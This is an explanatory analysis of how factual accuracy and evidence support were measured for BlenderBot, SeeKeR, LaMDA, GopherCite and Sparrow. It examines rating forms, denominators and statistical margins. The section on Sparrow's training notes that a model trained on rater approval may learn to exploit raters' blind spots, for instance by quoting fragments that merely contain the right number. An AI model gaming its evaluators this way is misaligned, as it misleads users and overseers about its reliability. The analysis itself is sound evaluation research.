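BlenderBot 1 had an error rate of 9.1% in the SeeKeR paper and 5.1% in the BlenderBot 3 report a few months later, which used the same rating form. Its share of knowledgeable replies dropped even more, from 36.2% to 14.7%. Crowdworkers rated 65% of BlenderBot 2's replies consistent in the earlier paper and 83% in the later one. Neither paper explains the changes. Different crowdworkers or conversation subjects could be responsible.

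BlenderBot 1's error rate changed by four percentage points between papers, more than the gap between BlenderBot 3 and any of its rivals. Error rates on this form are therefore comparable only within a single round of testing. In the side-by-side test, BlenderBot 3's error rate was about 60% lower than BlenderBot 1's, whereas comparing its 2.1% with BlenderBot 1's old 9.1% would suggest a reduction of three quarters.

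The crowdworkers still had little to check a reply against. According to the SeeKeR paper, they saw only the finished text, without the query or the copied passage, and had three minutes per turn.

### When the judges could look things up

The SeeKeR paper also reports a test on 100 topics that were in the news in January 2022. Models continued a sentence that began "In recent developments we have learned the following about", followed by the topic. An annotator then searched the internet and recorded whether the continuation contained any false information.

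One version of SeeKeR was factually incorrect in 2.9% of its replies when chatting with crowdworkers, but 42% of its continuations in the news test contained something false. Part of this gap must come from the task, because a news continuation always has to make a factual claim and a chat reply doesn't. Another part probably comes from the annotator's use of a search engine, which let them catch errors that a crowdworker would have missed.

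The news test also gives a clearer result for retrieval than the chats do. The largest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, made false statements in 73% of its continuations. After the researchers trained it to search, copy and respond, the rate fell to 58%. The two smaller sizes improved by 14 and 20 percentage points. The extra training may account for some of these improvements. GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters and did not search, made false statements in 62% of its continuations. It was more likely than the GPT-2 versions of SeeKeR to include something true, but it seldom mentioned anything recent.

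Copying didn't stop the models from mixing people up. A GPT-2 version of SeeKeR credited the critic Terry Teachout with *The New Jim Crow*, which is by Michelle Alexander. The search had found a web page that listed books by both.

The researchers adapted the news test to compare BlenderBot 3 directly with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback and that lacked web access. They chose 300 names from Wikipedia's list of current events for July 2022 and asked both systems for the latest news about each. A small group of expert evaluators, who could search the internet, compared the answers on three points.

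| Which answer is more ... | BlenderBot 3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 82% | 18% |
| Specific | 76% | 24% |
| True | 51% | 49% |

The evaluators could also declare a tie, and the researchers left ties out of the percentages without saying how many there were.

BlenderBot 3 gave more recent news than InstructGPT, but evaluators were no more likely to judge its answers the more truthful ones. InstructGPT often replied that it hadn't heard anything about the topic, which can hardly be false. BlenderBot 3 tended to copy from its search results, some of which were out of date, wrong or oddly formatted. Its answers were also more open to being proved wrong. Evaluators decided which response was more "specific" by asking which was easier to invalidate, so a response had to make claims that could be disproved to win on that measure.

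The scoring rules affect both of the main results. An out-of-date answer counted as more current than an answer with no information, so BlenderBot 3 could win on currency without being up to date. The researchers also helped it by adding "news july 2022" to its search queries. On truth, Shuster and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always declined to answer would be true 100% of the time. If BlenderBot 3 gave a correct answer and InstructGPT declined, the evaluators may have called it a tie. The 51% is therefore not the share of BlenderBot 3's answers that were true, and the report doesn't give that figure.

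### Which step went wrong

A developer can't tell from an error rate what to repair, because a bad reply may come from a poor search, from overlooking a good search result, or from a mistake in the writing. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, tried to separate these causes. They asked people what they would want from a chatbot with web access and collected 1,108 tasks, such as finding small hypoallergenic dog breeds. Crowdworkers then tried to complete the tasks with different chatbots. After each reply, they either said that nothing was wrong or chose what would have improved it: a better search query, more attention to the relevant search results, or some other change to the response. The resulting dataset is called FITS, for Feedback on Interactive Talk & Search.

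| Chatbot | Good replies | Search query at fault | Use of search results at fault | Response at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 24.8% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 22.8% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 33.2% | 12.1% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| SeeKeR | 49.3% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| BlenderBot 3 (175 billion) | 64.8% | 7.5% | 11.6% | 8.2% |

BlenderBot 3's most common fault was in how it used the search results. It did significantly better than SeeKeR on queries and on the response, but its fault rate in using results was not significantly lower (11.6%, against 12.5% for SeeKeR). BlenderBot 3 is about 60 times as large as SeeKeR and had more training, but it still had trouble finding the right passage to copy.

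Knowing which step failed also helped Xu and colleagues improve SeeKeR. Training it on people's corrections to its searches and choice of passages raised its share of good replies from 49.3% to 56.7%, while training it on corrected final replies raised the share only to 52.2%. BlenderBot 3 had learned from the same kind of step-by-step corrections before its own test, which gave it an advantage over the older chatbots on these tasks.

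However, the crowdworkers were guessing at why replies failed. They saw the search results only after they had blamed the chatbot's use of them. They blamed the search query for 11.9% of BlenderBot 1's replies, even though BlenderBot 1 can't search. The percentages also don't add up to 100 (BlenderBot 3's come to 92.1), and the paper doesn't explain the missing replies. Crowdworkers were also judging usefulness, so they could fail a true reply that ignored half of the user's request or pass a false one that sounded helpful.

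### What users could check and what they reported

Meta's public website let users compare a reply with its source. Clicking on a message opened a "look inside" view with the search query, the document that the model had drawn on and the passage it had copied.

Users could also give a message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons, including "Nonsensical / Incorrect". Users chose that reason for 1.1% of the large model's 9,197 messages (about 100) and 1.25% of the smaller model's 15,088 messages.

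The 1.1% counts only the messages that users chose to flag as incorrect or nonsensical, so it is not an error rate. Feedback was voluntary, and adding up the categories shows that about 93% of the large model's messages received none. An unflagged message might be correct, or the user might not have noticed the mistake or bothered to report it. The category also combines gibberish with false claims, and the denominator includes small talk. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample of the messages usually agreed with the users' verdicts, but the sample contained only messages that users had rated.

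Checking the sources could have caught one published failure. In a conversation about Coney Island, BlenderBot 3 brought up the Thunderbolt, drawing on a Wikipedia article about the ride. The researchers note that the model failed to understand the article, which states that the ride stopped operating in 1982 and was demolished in 2000.

Neither the BlenderBot 3 report nor the FITS study gives a figure for how often the displayed source supported the reply, because no one was asked to compare the two. The crowdworkers in the short conversations labeled replies using their own knowledge, and the judges in the news test looked for their own evidence. In the FITS study, people who opened the search results were picking out a passage the chatbot should have used. Users of the public website could compare a reply with its source, but the feedback menu had no option for reporting a mismatch.

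## What did LaMDA's groundedness score measure?

Google gave LaMDA's raters a search tool and told them to check every factual claim in a reply, whereas the crowdworkers who chatted with the BlenderBots had to spot errors from memory. By searching for themselves, LaMDA's raters confirmed 73.2% of the largest model's replies that made factual claims. Google calls this percentage LaMDA's groundedness. The published rating instructions contain no question about whether the page LaMDA linked to supported the reply, so the score doesn't measure that.

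### Three fractions

Thoppilan and colleagues define three scores, and each divides one count of replies by another:

Groundedness = replies with claims about the external world that authoritative sources can support ÷ all replies with claims about the external world

Informativeness = replies with information about the external world that known sources can support ÷ all replies

Citation accuracy = replies that cite the URLs of their sources ÷ all replies with explicit claims about the external world, leaving out well-known facts

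Groundedness is the share of LaMDA's factual replies that raters could confirm, and informativeness is the share of all its replies that they could confirm. Together, the two scores can be used to estimate how often LaMDA made factual claims. Google tested 784 replies, and an informativeness of 62.3% means that raters could confirm about 488 of them. If those 488 are 73.2% of the factual replies, as the groundedness score implies, then about 667 replies made factual claims and raters could not confirm about 179 of those. The other 117 or so made no factual claim.

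LaMDA's citation accuracy was 65%, so about a third of the replies that needed a link had none. This measure excludes well-known facts such as "horses have four legs". It counts a link even if the linked page doesn't support the claim or the claim is false. In one published conversation, a user asked how many apples are left if you start with 184,624 and give away 18,371. LaMDA answered 6 instead of 166,253 and linked to a homework help site. That reply would fail on groundedness, but its link would count toward citation accuracy.

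Nor do the two percentages reveal how many replies were both confirmed and linked. If they had the same denominator, the overlap could be anywhere from 38% to 65%. (The denominators differ slightly because of the well-known facts.)

### What the raters had to decide

The test used 784 points in conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset also used in the first BlenderBot 2 experiment. At each point, the model wrote the next reply, and a majority vote of three crowdworkers determined its rating.

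The raters first said whether the conversation was understandable, then whether the reply contained any factual claims. One claim was enough for a yes, and raters who were unsure also had to answer yes. Statements about the speaker, the user or an obscure person didn't count as factual claims. But raters had to treat any reply with a URL as containing a factual claim, whatever else it said.

The third question was "Is B's response factually correct?", where B is the chatbot. Raters had to look up each claim and rely on good sources, such as an official website for business hours. They answered no if anything in the reply wasn't the general consensus in the search results. They could answer "Not Sure" for claims that were disputed or couldn't be verified objectively. Thoppilan and colleagues don't explain how "Not Sure" answers affected the score, but presumably those replies didn't count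 as grounded.

So the raters were judging whether claims were true, using agreement among web pages as the standard. In one way this is stricter than comparing a reply with a retrieved passage. An outdated copy of Wikipedia supported the claim that Thierry Henry managed Monaco, but a rater with a search engine would probably have rejected it. A misconception that most websites repeat could still pass.

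Each reply also passed or failed as a whole, so one with four correct facts and one mistake failed, just like one with no correct facts. LaMDA's accuracy per claim was therefore probably higher than 73.2%.

Raters also had to fail any reply with a link that "cannot be verified/opened". The rest of the instructions concern the rater's own searches, though a careful rater might take "verified" to mean reading the linked page. Under the instructions as written, a correct reply would pass even if its link opened an irrelevant page.

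A link can be only loosely related to the reply it accompanies. In one published example, LaMDA was asked how long pickling takes. It answered that it usually fermented its own cucumbers for a couple of hours, and it linked to a pickle recipe. The test doesn't count talk about the speaker as factual unless the reply includes a link. Because this one did, raters would have had to count it as factual and check it, although no search could confirm LaMDA's claim about its own pickling.

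There is little evidence on how consistently the raters applied these rules. Thoppilan and colleagues didn't study patterns of disagreement among crowdworkers, and they acknowledge making only limited efforts to compare the ratings with those of experts. The only expert reference set they describe is for safety ratings. We don't know how many of the 784 verdicts were split two to one.

In the blog post announcing the results, Thoppilan and colleagues say they designed the groundedness test to be especially difficult, so LaMDA may do better in ordinary conversation. But the test conversations were about topics Wikipedia covers, which made sources easy to find. A user asking about a local bus route might see worse results.

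### Draft, search, rewrite

LaMDA can use a toolset made up of a search system, a calculator and a translator. After drafting a reply, the model takes the conversation and the draft as input and generates a new line of text. If the line begins with "TS", for toolset, the program sends the rest of it to all three tools and returns any results to the model. If the line begins with "User", the program shows the rest to the user. The model can search several times before it replies, up to a limit set by the developers.

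In the simplest case, the model uses the search result to correct its draft. For example, after drafting "He is 31 years old right now" about Rafael Nadal, it sends the query "Rafael Nadal's age", gets back "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35", and replies that he is 35.

The Gascoigne conversation described earlier is harder because the search found nothing for or against the draft's claim about Miró. Repeating the query "Miró and Gascoigne" returned only the second-ranked snippet, which came from the same museum page as the first. The model could make up to four queries in this conversation, but it stopped after two and wrote its reply about flower arrangement.

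The user had asked what LaMDA thought of Gascoigne's sculptures. In its draft, LaMDA preferred her later work to her earlier work and added the false claim about Miró. The final reply omits both the preference and the claim. A rater would rightly mark it as correct, but LaMDA avoided the error by changing the subject.

LaMDA drafts a response before it searches, so it may make a claim from its training and then find a page that matches. The link therefore doesn't necessarily show where the claim came from.

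Snippets from the open web come with a URL, but calculator results and facts that the search system supplies directly, such as the current time, don't. A reply based on a source without a URL could be correct and still lower the citation accuracy.

### Learning from people's edits

LaMDA learned to search by imitating crowdworkers. Google collected 4,000 conversations, totaling 40,000 turns, in which crowdworkers corrected LaMDA's statements using the same tools and text-only interface that LaMDA used. Some crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA themselves, and others went through earlier conversations turn by turn.

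Crowdworkers decided whether each statement made a claim that might need a source. If it did, they searched until they were satisfied, and they could then rewrite the statement with what they had found. They had to cite any web page they used. The model learned from the queries and the rewritten statements. In another 9,000 turns, crowdworkers labeled the model's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect, which taught it to rank its options.

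Google exempted from checking both common knowledge and claims about the character that LaMDA improvises in conversation, such as "I baked three cakes last week". If three crowdworkers all said they knew a claim to be true, the researchers assumed that it was. Both exemptions are reasonable, since it would be tiresome for a chatbot to cite sources for facts like the number of legs on a horse. But three people can easily share a misconception, and in that case the model would have learned not to check it.

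The final test kept only the exemption for statements about the speaker. Raters had to look up well-known facts too, although these didn't count toward the citation score.

### How much came from search

An appendix to the LaMDA paper gives scores for three model sizes. For the largest, it also gives scores for an intermediate version that Google had tuned for quality and safety but not yet trained to search. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

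| Model | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with factual claims | Unsupported replies, out of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 2 billion parameters | 45.0% | 29.2% | 65% | 36% |
| Pre-trained, 8 billion | 47.1% | 29.5% | 63% | 33% |
| Pre-trained, 137 billion | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
| Quality and safety tuning, 137 billion | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 53.0% | 41.8% | 79% | 37% |
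| LaMDA, 8 billion | 64.6% | 50.2% | 78% | 28% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

Size alone raised groundedness from 45.0% for the smallest pre-trained model to 57.9% for the largest. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize more uncommon facts. If the trend between 8 billion and 137 billion parameters continued, a pre-trained model would need to be more than 50 times as large as the largest one to reach LaMDA's 73.2%. In *Notes on Google's LaMDA paper*, the researcher Owain Evans guesses from a naive extrapolation that a model without the tuning could match LaMDA's improvements without being hugely bigger, which looks optimistic for groundedness.

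Quality and safety tuning added 10 points without any search. This is plausible because the tuning also favored factual accuracy. Google told the quality raters to mark a reply as not making sense if anything in it was "factually wrong". The model learned to predict these ratings, drafted several replies, and chose among them with a formula that gave making sense three times the weight of either being specific or being interesting. The safety rules also prohibited some kinds of misinformation. Evans notes that the objectives for quality, safety and groundedness overlap.

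The last stage of tuning, in which the model learned to search, raised groundedness from 67.9% to 73.2%. This gain of 5.3 points is about a third of the total gain from tuning. It is only about twice its standard error if we treat the replies as independent, so the evidence that this stage improved groundedness is modest. The same stage raised informativeness by 11.8 points, which is far too large a gain to be due to chance.

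After learning to search, the model made factual claims in 85% of its replies, up from 74%, and raters could confirm a larger share of those claims. It gave many more supported replies, but unsupported replies fell only from 24 to 23 in every hundred. The rebuilt BlenderBot 2 in the SeeKeR paper showed the same pattern. The 2-billion-parameter LaMDA produced slightly more unsupported replies than the untuned model of that size, even though its groundedness was 8 points higher.

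Some of the rise in factual replies may be an artifact of the rating form. Only the final model had learned to add links, and any reply with a link automatically counted as factual. Links could also have raised the groundedness score, because a rater can follow a link straight to a page that supports the claim, but without one has to think of a search query and may give up.

Even the 5.3-point gain can't be attributed to search alone. The last stage gave the model a toolset and also trained it on tens of thousands of turns in which people had corrected or replaced doubtful statements. The model could have learned from those examples to make safer claims, whether or not it searched. Testing the finished model with its tools disconnected would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test. Search might also have brought a bigger gain if the researchers had taught the pre-trained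 model to search before tuning it for quality, because there would have been more errors to fix.

The human comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of search. Google asked crowdworkers to write replies, some with access to the search tools and some without. Thoppilan and colleagues plot the scores without printing the numbers, but they report that people made well-supported claims at a higher rate when they could search. The largest LaMDA was more informative than people without search and far less informative than people with it. Thoppilan and colleagues note that the crowdworkers may be a weak baseline, since they had little training and no incentive to write excellent replies. People trained in research would presumably have beaten LaMDA by a wider margin.

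### What the rewriting step changes

LaMDA's raters could search anywhere, so a reply could pass even if the model's own searches had returned nothing relevant. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran LaMDA's search-and-rewrite step on answers it had written in question-and-answer conversations, then had annotators judge each sentence against the documents LaMDA had retrieved. This method builds on the framework of Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, which Thoppilan and colleagues call more precise than their own approach.

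The retrieved documents supported 16.0% of the sentences before rewriting and 27.1% afterward. Gao and colleagues also ran LaMDA's rewriting step on two sets of passages written by PaLM, another Google model, and support rose by similar amounts, 12 and 11 points. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which model wrote the text or what it was about.

Comparing the 27.1% with LaMDA's groundedness of 73.2% is unfair to LaMDA, because the lower figure counts every sentence, including any that needed no source, such as "I agree." A sentence also failed if the retrieved documents didn't cover it, even if other pages on the web did.

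The annotators also judged whether the new text kept the intent of the original. LaMDA's rewriting step fully preserved it in only 21.3% of cases. For example, given a passage about who chaired an Indian government pay commission and when it reported, LaMDA returned a remark about the minimum salary the commission had recommended. RARR, Gao and colleagues' rival system, preserved the intent in 95.6% of cases, and its final text had about the same level of support as LaMDA's, at 28.3%.

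Gao and colleagues rightly stress that Google never optimized LaMDA to preserve a text, and that a chatbot can often choose among several acceptable replies. Someone chatting about sculpture may be happy to hear about flower arrangement. But the result suggests that the Gascoigne conversation was typical, and that LaMDA often arrived at a supported claim by replacing the original instead of correcting it. If the user had asked a specific question, the replacement might be true and well sourced but not answer it. The groundedness form had no question about whether the reply answered the user.

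### LaMDA as Mount Everest

Google also tested LaMDA in two roles, as a music recommender and as Mount Everest. The researchers created the Everest role just by starting each conversation with a greeting in which LaMDA introduced itself as the mountain. Crowdworkers chatted with both characters, and with versions played by the pre-trained model, for a total of 600 turns. Other crowdworkers then rated the replies, marking a reply as helpful only if they found it useful and its information was correct according to their own searches.

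| Role | Helpful, pre-trained model | Helpful, LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% | 65% |
| Music recommender | 31% | 57% |

These are large improvements, but they reflect everything Google did after pre-training. When a user asked for Mount Everest's height, the pre-trained model, playing the mountain, answered that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the user was probably not worthy of such information. LaMDA answered that it was over 29,000 feet. Some of that improvement is in politeness, and LaMDA may not have needed search to give the height.

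About 30% of LaMDA's replies as Everest contained facts that the raters couldn't attribute to known sources. The raters had to mark such replies as unhelpful, so they make up most of the 35% that weren't helpful. In the groundedness test, raters couldn't confirm 23% of all replies. That is somewhat better than the 30% for Everest, but with perhaps 150 replies in that role, the difference could be chance. About 7% of the music recommender's replies contained a broken link.

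Thoppilan and colleagues write that their progress on groundedness is limited to simple questions of fact and that more complex reasoning remains an open problem. LaMDA could also get simple facts wrong over the course of a conversation. When a user asked when Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, LaMDA replied that there was no evidence he ever had and linked to a history site. The user tried again, and LaMDA repeated that he had only gone into space. A few turns later, the user asked what Gagarin had collected on the moon, and LaMDA answered that he had brought back moon rocks. The groundedness test would have missed this kind of contradiction because the model wrote only one reply in each test conversation.

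## What did raters check when they found Sparrow's evidence supportive 78% of the time?

Sparrow showed a short excerpt from a web page beside its reply, whereas LaMDA gave users a link. Raters read Sparrow's reply and excerpt together and decided whether the excerpt convinced them. They judged 78% of these replies to be both plausible and supported. That percentage covers only the factual turns on which Sparrow showed an excerpt. Across all factual turns, including those without an excerpt, the share with convincing evidence is about 66%.

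### GopherCite's quotations

The phrase "supported and plausible" comes from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters that answered single questions but not follow-ups. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* how GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search, read long extracts from the results, and wrote an answer followed by a page's title and a quotation from it, which had to be exact. GopherCite learned from examples how to copy text, and its software could also block any word in a quotation that didn't continue a passage in the retrieved pages.

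Even an exact quotation may not show where an answer came from. GopherCite wrote the answer first and then a quotation to go with it. Menick and colleagues trained the model to make the two agree, but they did not try to guarantee that the quotation explains why the model gave that answer.

Raters could mark each answer as plausible, supported, or both. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters couldn't mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false or needed any further information. They weren't allowed to search the web, and they were told to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

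An answer can be supported by its evidence without being a plausible reply to the question. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that do, and it quoted a page that contained the same claim. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it didn't explain why. The reverse happened when GopherCite gave an exact date for the events in a poem but quoted lines that contain no date. Raters found that answer plausible but unsupported.

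The test questions came from two collections. One consists of short factual questions that people had typed into Google. The other comes from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

| How GopherCite produced its answer | Short factual questions (115) | Requests for explanations (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
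| Supervised model, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

(The percentages are the shares of answers that raters found supported and plausible, with margins of about 6 to 8 points. The last row uses 64 answers for the factual questions and 16 for the explanations.)

Generating many answers and showing only the one that a reward model scored highest made a large difference. A reward model is a second network, trained on raters' choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Like the raters, it was given only the answer and the quotation, so it couldn't check the quotation against the rest of the page.

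The most reassuring results come from the controls, which show that raters didn't simply approve answers they knew or guessed to be true. When the researchers paired the correct answer to a factual question with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters passed only 3.5% of the pairs. When the researchers used the article's first sentence instead, raters passed 19.1%. Raters weren't lenient either, since they passed only 83.5% of the answers and passages that people had picked by hand.

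GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, raters passed more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations. But out of 100 factual questions, GopherCite gave about 80 good answers if it attempted them all and about 63 if it attempted only 70, so the 30 it declined included about 17 that it would have answered well. For explanations, only about 11 of the 30 answers it held back were good.

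### What a Sparrow rater saw

Glaese and colleagues adapted this method to conversation. Sparrow's search query went to Google, and a program cut a fragment from each result, starting up to 100 characters before the snippet that Google returned. Each reply drew on one fragment, which the rater saw with the page's title. GopherCite could quote from anywhere in a much longer text, but Sparrow could not because its input also had to hold the whole conversation and its instructions.

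The rater first read the conversation up to the user's latest message and answered a question about search. The rater saw the possible replies, each with its own questions, only after that.

| When | Question |
|---|---|
| Before any reply appears | Should the AI search the internet to support its response? |
| For a reply with evidence | Is the response plausible (reasonable, on topic, could be true)? |
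| | Does the evidence shown beside the response support it? |
| For a reply without evidence | Is this response plausible? |
| | Could this response be supported by quoting facts from the internet? |

Raters were told in a note that evidence supports a reply if it "convinces you that the answer is correct". They didn't have to open the page or look for a source that disagreed. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that a reply can pass this test without being factually correct, and they separately checked whether a smaller set of replies was true.

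The 500-character limit on fragments, roughly 80 words, makes some errors nearly impossible to spot. When a user asked for the most performed Shakespeare play, Sparrow named *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and said it had been staged 118 times. The fragment gives the same number, but the full page shows that 118 counts only productions within a sample of 1,000. A rater who saw only the fragment couldn't have known this.

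Other errors are easier to catch. Asked what happens if a black hole spins very fast, Sparrow brought in the "no-hair theorem", which the fragment doesn't mention. In a conversation about sports, it claimed that swimmers cover 100 meters in 7.88 seconds. The fragment lists "7.88" next to swimming without a unit, and the number is really a score out of ten for how fast-paced the sport is. A rater might well reject the claim as absurd, but less because of the fragment than because of what most people know about swimming. (The paper doesn't report how raters judged these three replies.)

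A short excerpt can also contain too little to support a true claim. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The claim follows from a list of the presidents' occupations, but probably no page states it in a sentence a chatbot could quote. Sparrow could show only one fragment at a time, so it would also fail to support claims that need two sources.

### How the ratings fed the training

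DeepMind collected its training data with the same questions. In the main task, raters saw four replies to the same message, two without evidence and two with a fragment each. After answering the questions about each reply, they picked the one they thought best. Their choices gave the researchers information about the quality of the reply and the search query, and about whether evidence was worth showing. The team collected 32,405 four-way comparisons and reused 23,412 pairs of answers from the GopherCite project.

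A reward model learned to predict the choices. It gives each reply a score, *r*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

Probability that a rater picks a reply = e^*r* for that reply ÷ the sum of e^*r* over all the replies on offer

If four replies score 2, 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 1, so the rater has a 61% chance of choosing the first reply.

The same model was also trained to predict, for each reply with evidence, whether raters had marked the reply as both supported and plausible. Wrong predictions added to the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. This pushed the model to detect whether a fragment supported a reply, and Glaese and colleagues found that it also improved the predictions of preference.

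Sparrow uses the reward model every time it replies to a user. It writes four candidate replies without searching. It also writes two search queries, takes two results from each, and writes one reply from each result, which makes eight candidates in total. Another model estimates how likely each candidate is to follow DeepMind's rules, such as a ban on financial advice. The program combines the two judgements:

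Score = e^*r* ÷ (e^*r* + e^*a*) × the average rule score

Here *a* is the reward model's average score on a set of test replies. The rule scores are combined using a geometric mean, so a single very low score reduces the result sharply. The first part of the formula is 0.5 for an average reply and approaches 1 for an excellent one. The user sees only the highest-scoring candidate. This procedure, called reranking, also determines whether the user sees any evidence, since half of the candidates have none.

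Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change Sparrow itself. The model writes a reply, the reward models score it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward combines preference and rule scores, with a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting. It has no separate term for support, so evidence that supports the reply helps only if it raises the preference scores, and one of the two preference models was trained only on replies without evidence.

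### Trained on approval and scored on approval

The 78% therefore measures how often raters approved of a system that DeepMind had trained and selected for rater approval. This is harmless if raters are good at recognizing sound evidence, because the system will learn to find it. But if raters share a weakness, such as trusting any fragment that contains the right number, training will favor replies that exploit it, and raters will count those replies as successes in the final test.

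An answer can be supported by evidence without being true, as tests of GopherCite show. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat falsehoods. Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible. In a separate test, raters saw the same answers without the quotations but with a list of trusted correct answers, and they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Gopher, the model DeepMind used to build GopherCite, scored 21.2% on that test without any quotations.

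For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true but accepted them anyway. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format. Hardly anyone publishes a page to say that Red Bull can't make wings grow, so it's much easier to find a quote for the false answer than for the true one. This is probably much less of a problem for ordinary questions, whose correct answers are usually written down somewhere.

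Some evidence suggests that raters don't approve every answer the reward model scores highly. When the reinforcement-learning version of GopherCite chose from more explanations, raters found fewer of its choices plausible, apparently because the reward model had started to favor answers that people didn't. But raters who compared GopherCite's explanations with answers from Reddit often based their preference on an answer's structure instead of its content. Training a system on such preferences may improve its presentation more than its evidence.

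Menick and colleagues recruited new raters, who hadn't supplied any of the training data, for the tests on explanations and on TruthfulQA. Glaese and colleagues describe no such separation for Sparrow. Using new raters guards against a model that has learned the quirks of particular people, but it doesn't help if raters see only a fragment of the page. Raters would need to open the page and look for contrary evidence to address that problem.

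### How much came from choosing among replies

Raters judged seven versions of the chatbot, all based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The conversations began with 200 test messages, half from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and half from people the researchers had told to ask Sparrow factual questions. In the "prompted" versions, Chinchilla gets written instructions and an example conversation but no further training. The researchers trained the "supervised" versions to imitate replies that raters had preferred.

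| System | Supported and plausible | Evidence rate | Share of all factual turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, choosing when to search | 57% ± 4.8 (n = 286) | 84% | 48% |
| Prompted, always searching | 61% ± 1.8 (n = 1,983) | 100% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning, two candidates | 68% ± 4.5 (n = 297) | 87% | 59% |
| Prompted, choosing when to search | 70% ± 5.7 (n = 174) | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted, eight candidates | 71% ± 4.0 (n = 345) | 88% | 62% |
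| Supervised, eight candidates | 76% ± 3.7 (n = 364) | 91% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, eight candidates (Sparrow) | 78% ± 4.6 (n = 220) | 84% | 66% |

The second column covers only factual turns on which the system showed evidence, and *n* is the number of those turns. The evidence rate is how often the system showed evidence on turns that raters thought needed it. The last column is the product of the two percentages.

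The margins in the table are 90% confidence intervals, recalculated from the percentages and sample sizes. The paper describes its own margins as 90% intervals, but they match a single standard error, which is only about 60% as wide. The recalculated margins are still a little too narrow, because the calculation assumes the turns are independent.

Reranking raised the supervised model's score from 57% to 76%, a gain far too large to be due to chance. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, reranking eight candidates instead of two raised the score from 68% to 78%. We don't know how that model would score without reranking, because even the two-candidate version picks between a reply with evidence and one without.

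The prompted model with eight candidates reached 71% even though the model writing the answers had no special training. The reward model and the rule model did all the selecting. Training the writer as well raised the score to 78%, a gain of 7 points, which is about 1.9 times its standard error. Moving from the supervised model to reinforcement learning, with eight candidates each, added only 2 points with a standard error of 3.6 points, so this measure doesn't show which version is better. DeepMind had other reasons to choose reinforcement learning, since that version did best when raters' overall preferences and resistance to attempts to make it break the rules were considered together.

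However, the benefit of reranking depends on the comparison. When the prompted model could choose when to search, it reached 70% support without reranking, only a point below its score with eight candidates. It did this by showing evidence on just 70% of the turns that needed it. With reranking, it showed evidence on 88% of those turns with about the same level of support, an improvement that the second column doesn't show.

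### From 78% to 66%

Sparrow showed evidence on 220 factual turns. Raters found the evidence convincing and the reply plausible on about 172 of these (78%), and the reply failed on the other 48 or so. Since Sparrow's evidence rate was 84%, raters must have wanted evidence on about 262 turns, including about 42 where Sparrow showed none. Sparrow therefore gave a plausible reply with convincing evidence on about 66% of the turns where raters wanted evidence (172 of 262).

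The abstract of Sparrow's paper accurately limits the 78% to "evidence provided by Sparrow". The conclusion contains the looser claim that Sparrow can "correctly cite evidence 78% of the time for factual questions", which a reader could easily take to include the questions on which Sparrow cited nothing.

The order of the systems changes when we count every factual turn. The supervised model with eight candidates gives convincing evidence in 69% of them and Sparrow in 66%, although this gap could also be chance. A simple baseline, the prompted model that always searches, reaches 61%. DeepMind's training and reranking therefore added only about 5 points, and with about 262 turns for Sparrow, even this gain isn't certain.

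This comparison is somewhat unfair to Sparrow. The calculation doesn't penalize a chatbot that always searches for showing a web page with its answer to "How are you?" A turn without evidence also isn't always a failure, since a chatbot that declines to diagnose an illness has nothing to cite. Still, the comparison suggests that much of Sparrow's advantage came from not showing evidence when it was weak.

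### When Sparrow showed nothing

To test whether Sparrow searched for evidence when it was needed, Glaese and colleagues compared its behavior with raters' answers to the first question, whether the AI should search. They added 100 conversational questions because the main test set consisted mostly of requests for information. Sparrow and the raters agreed on more than 90% of 631 turns. This is impressive for a system that had learned only from people's choices between replies, but the figure depends on the mix of questions, and small talk is presumably easy to recognize.

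On about 44 turns, or 7% of all turns including small talk, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow showed none. These were 16% of the turns that needed evidence, since Sparrow provided it on the other 84%. If the overall agreement was above 90%, Sparrow showed unwanted evidence on at most about 3% of all turns.

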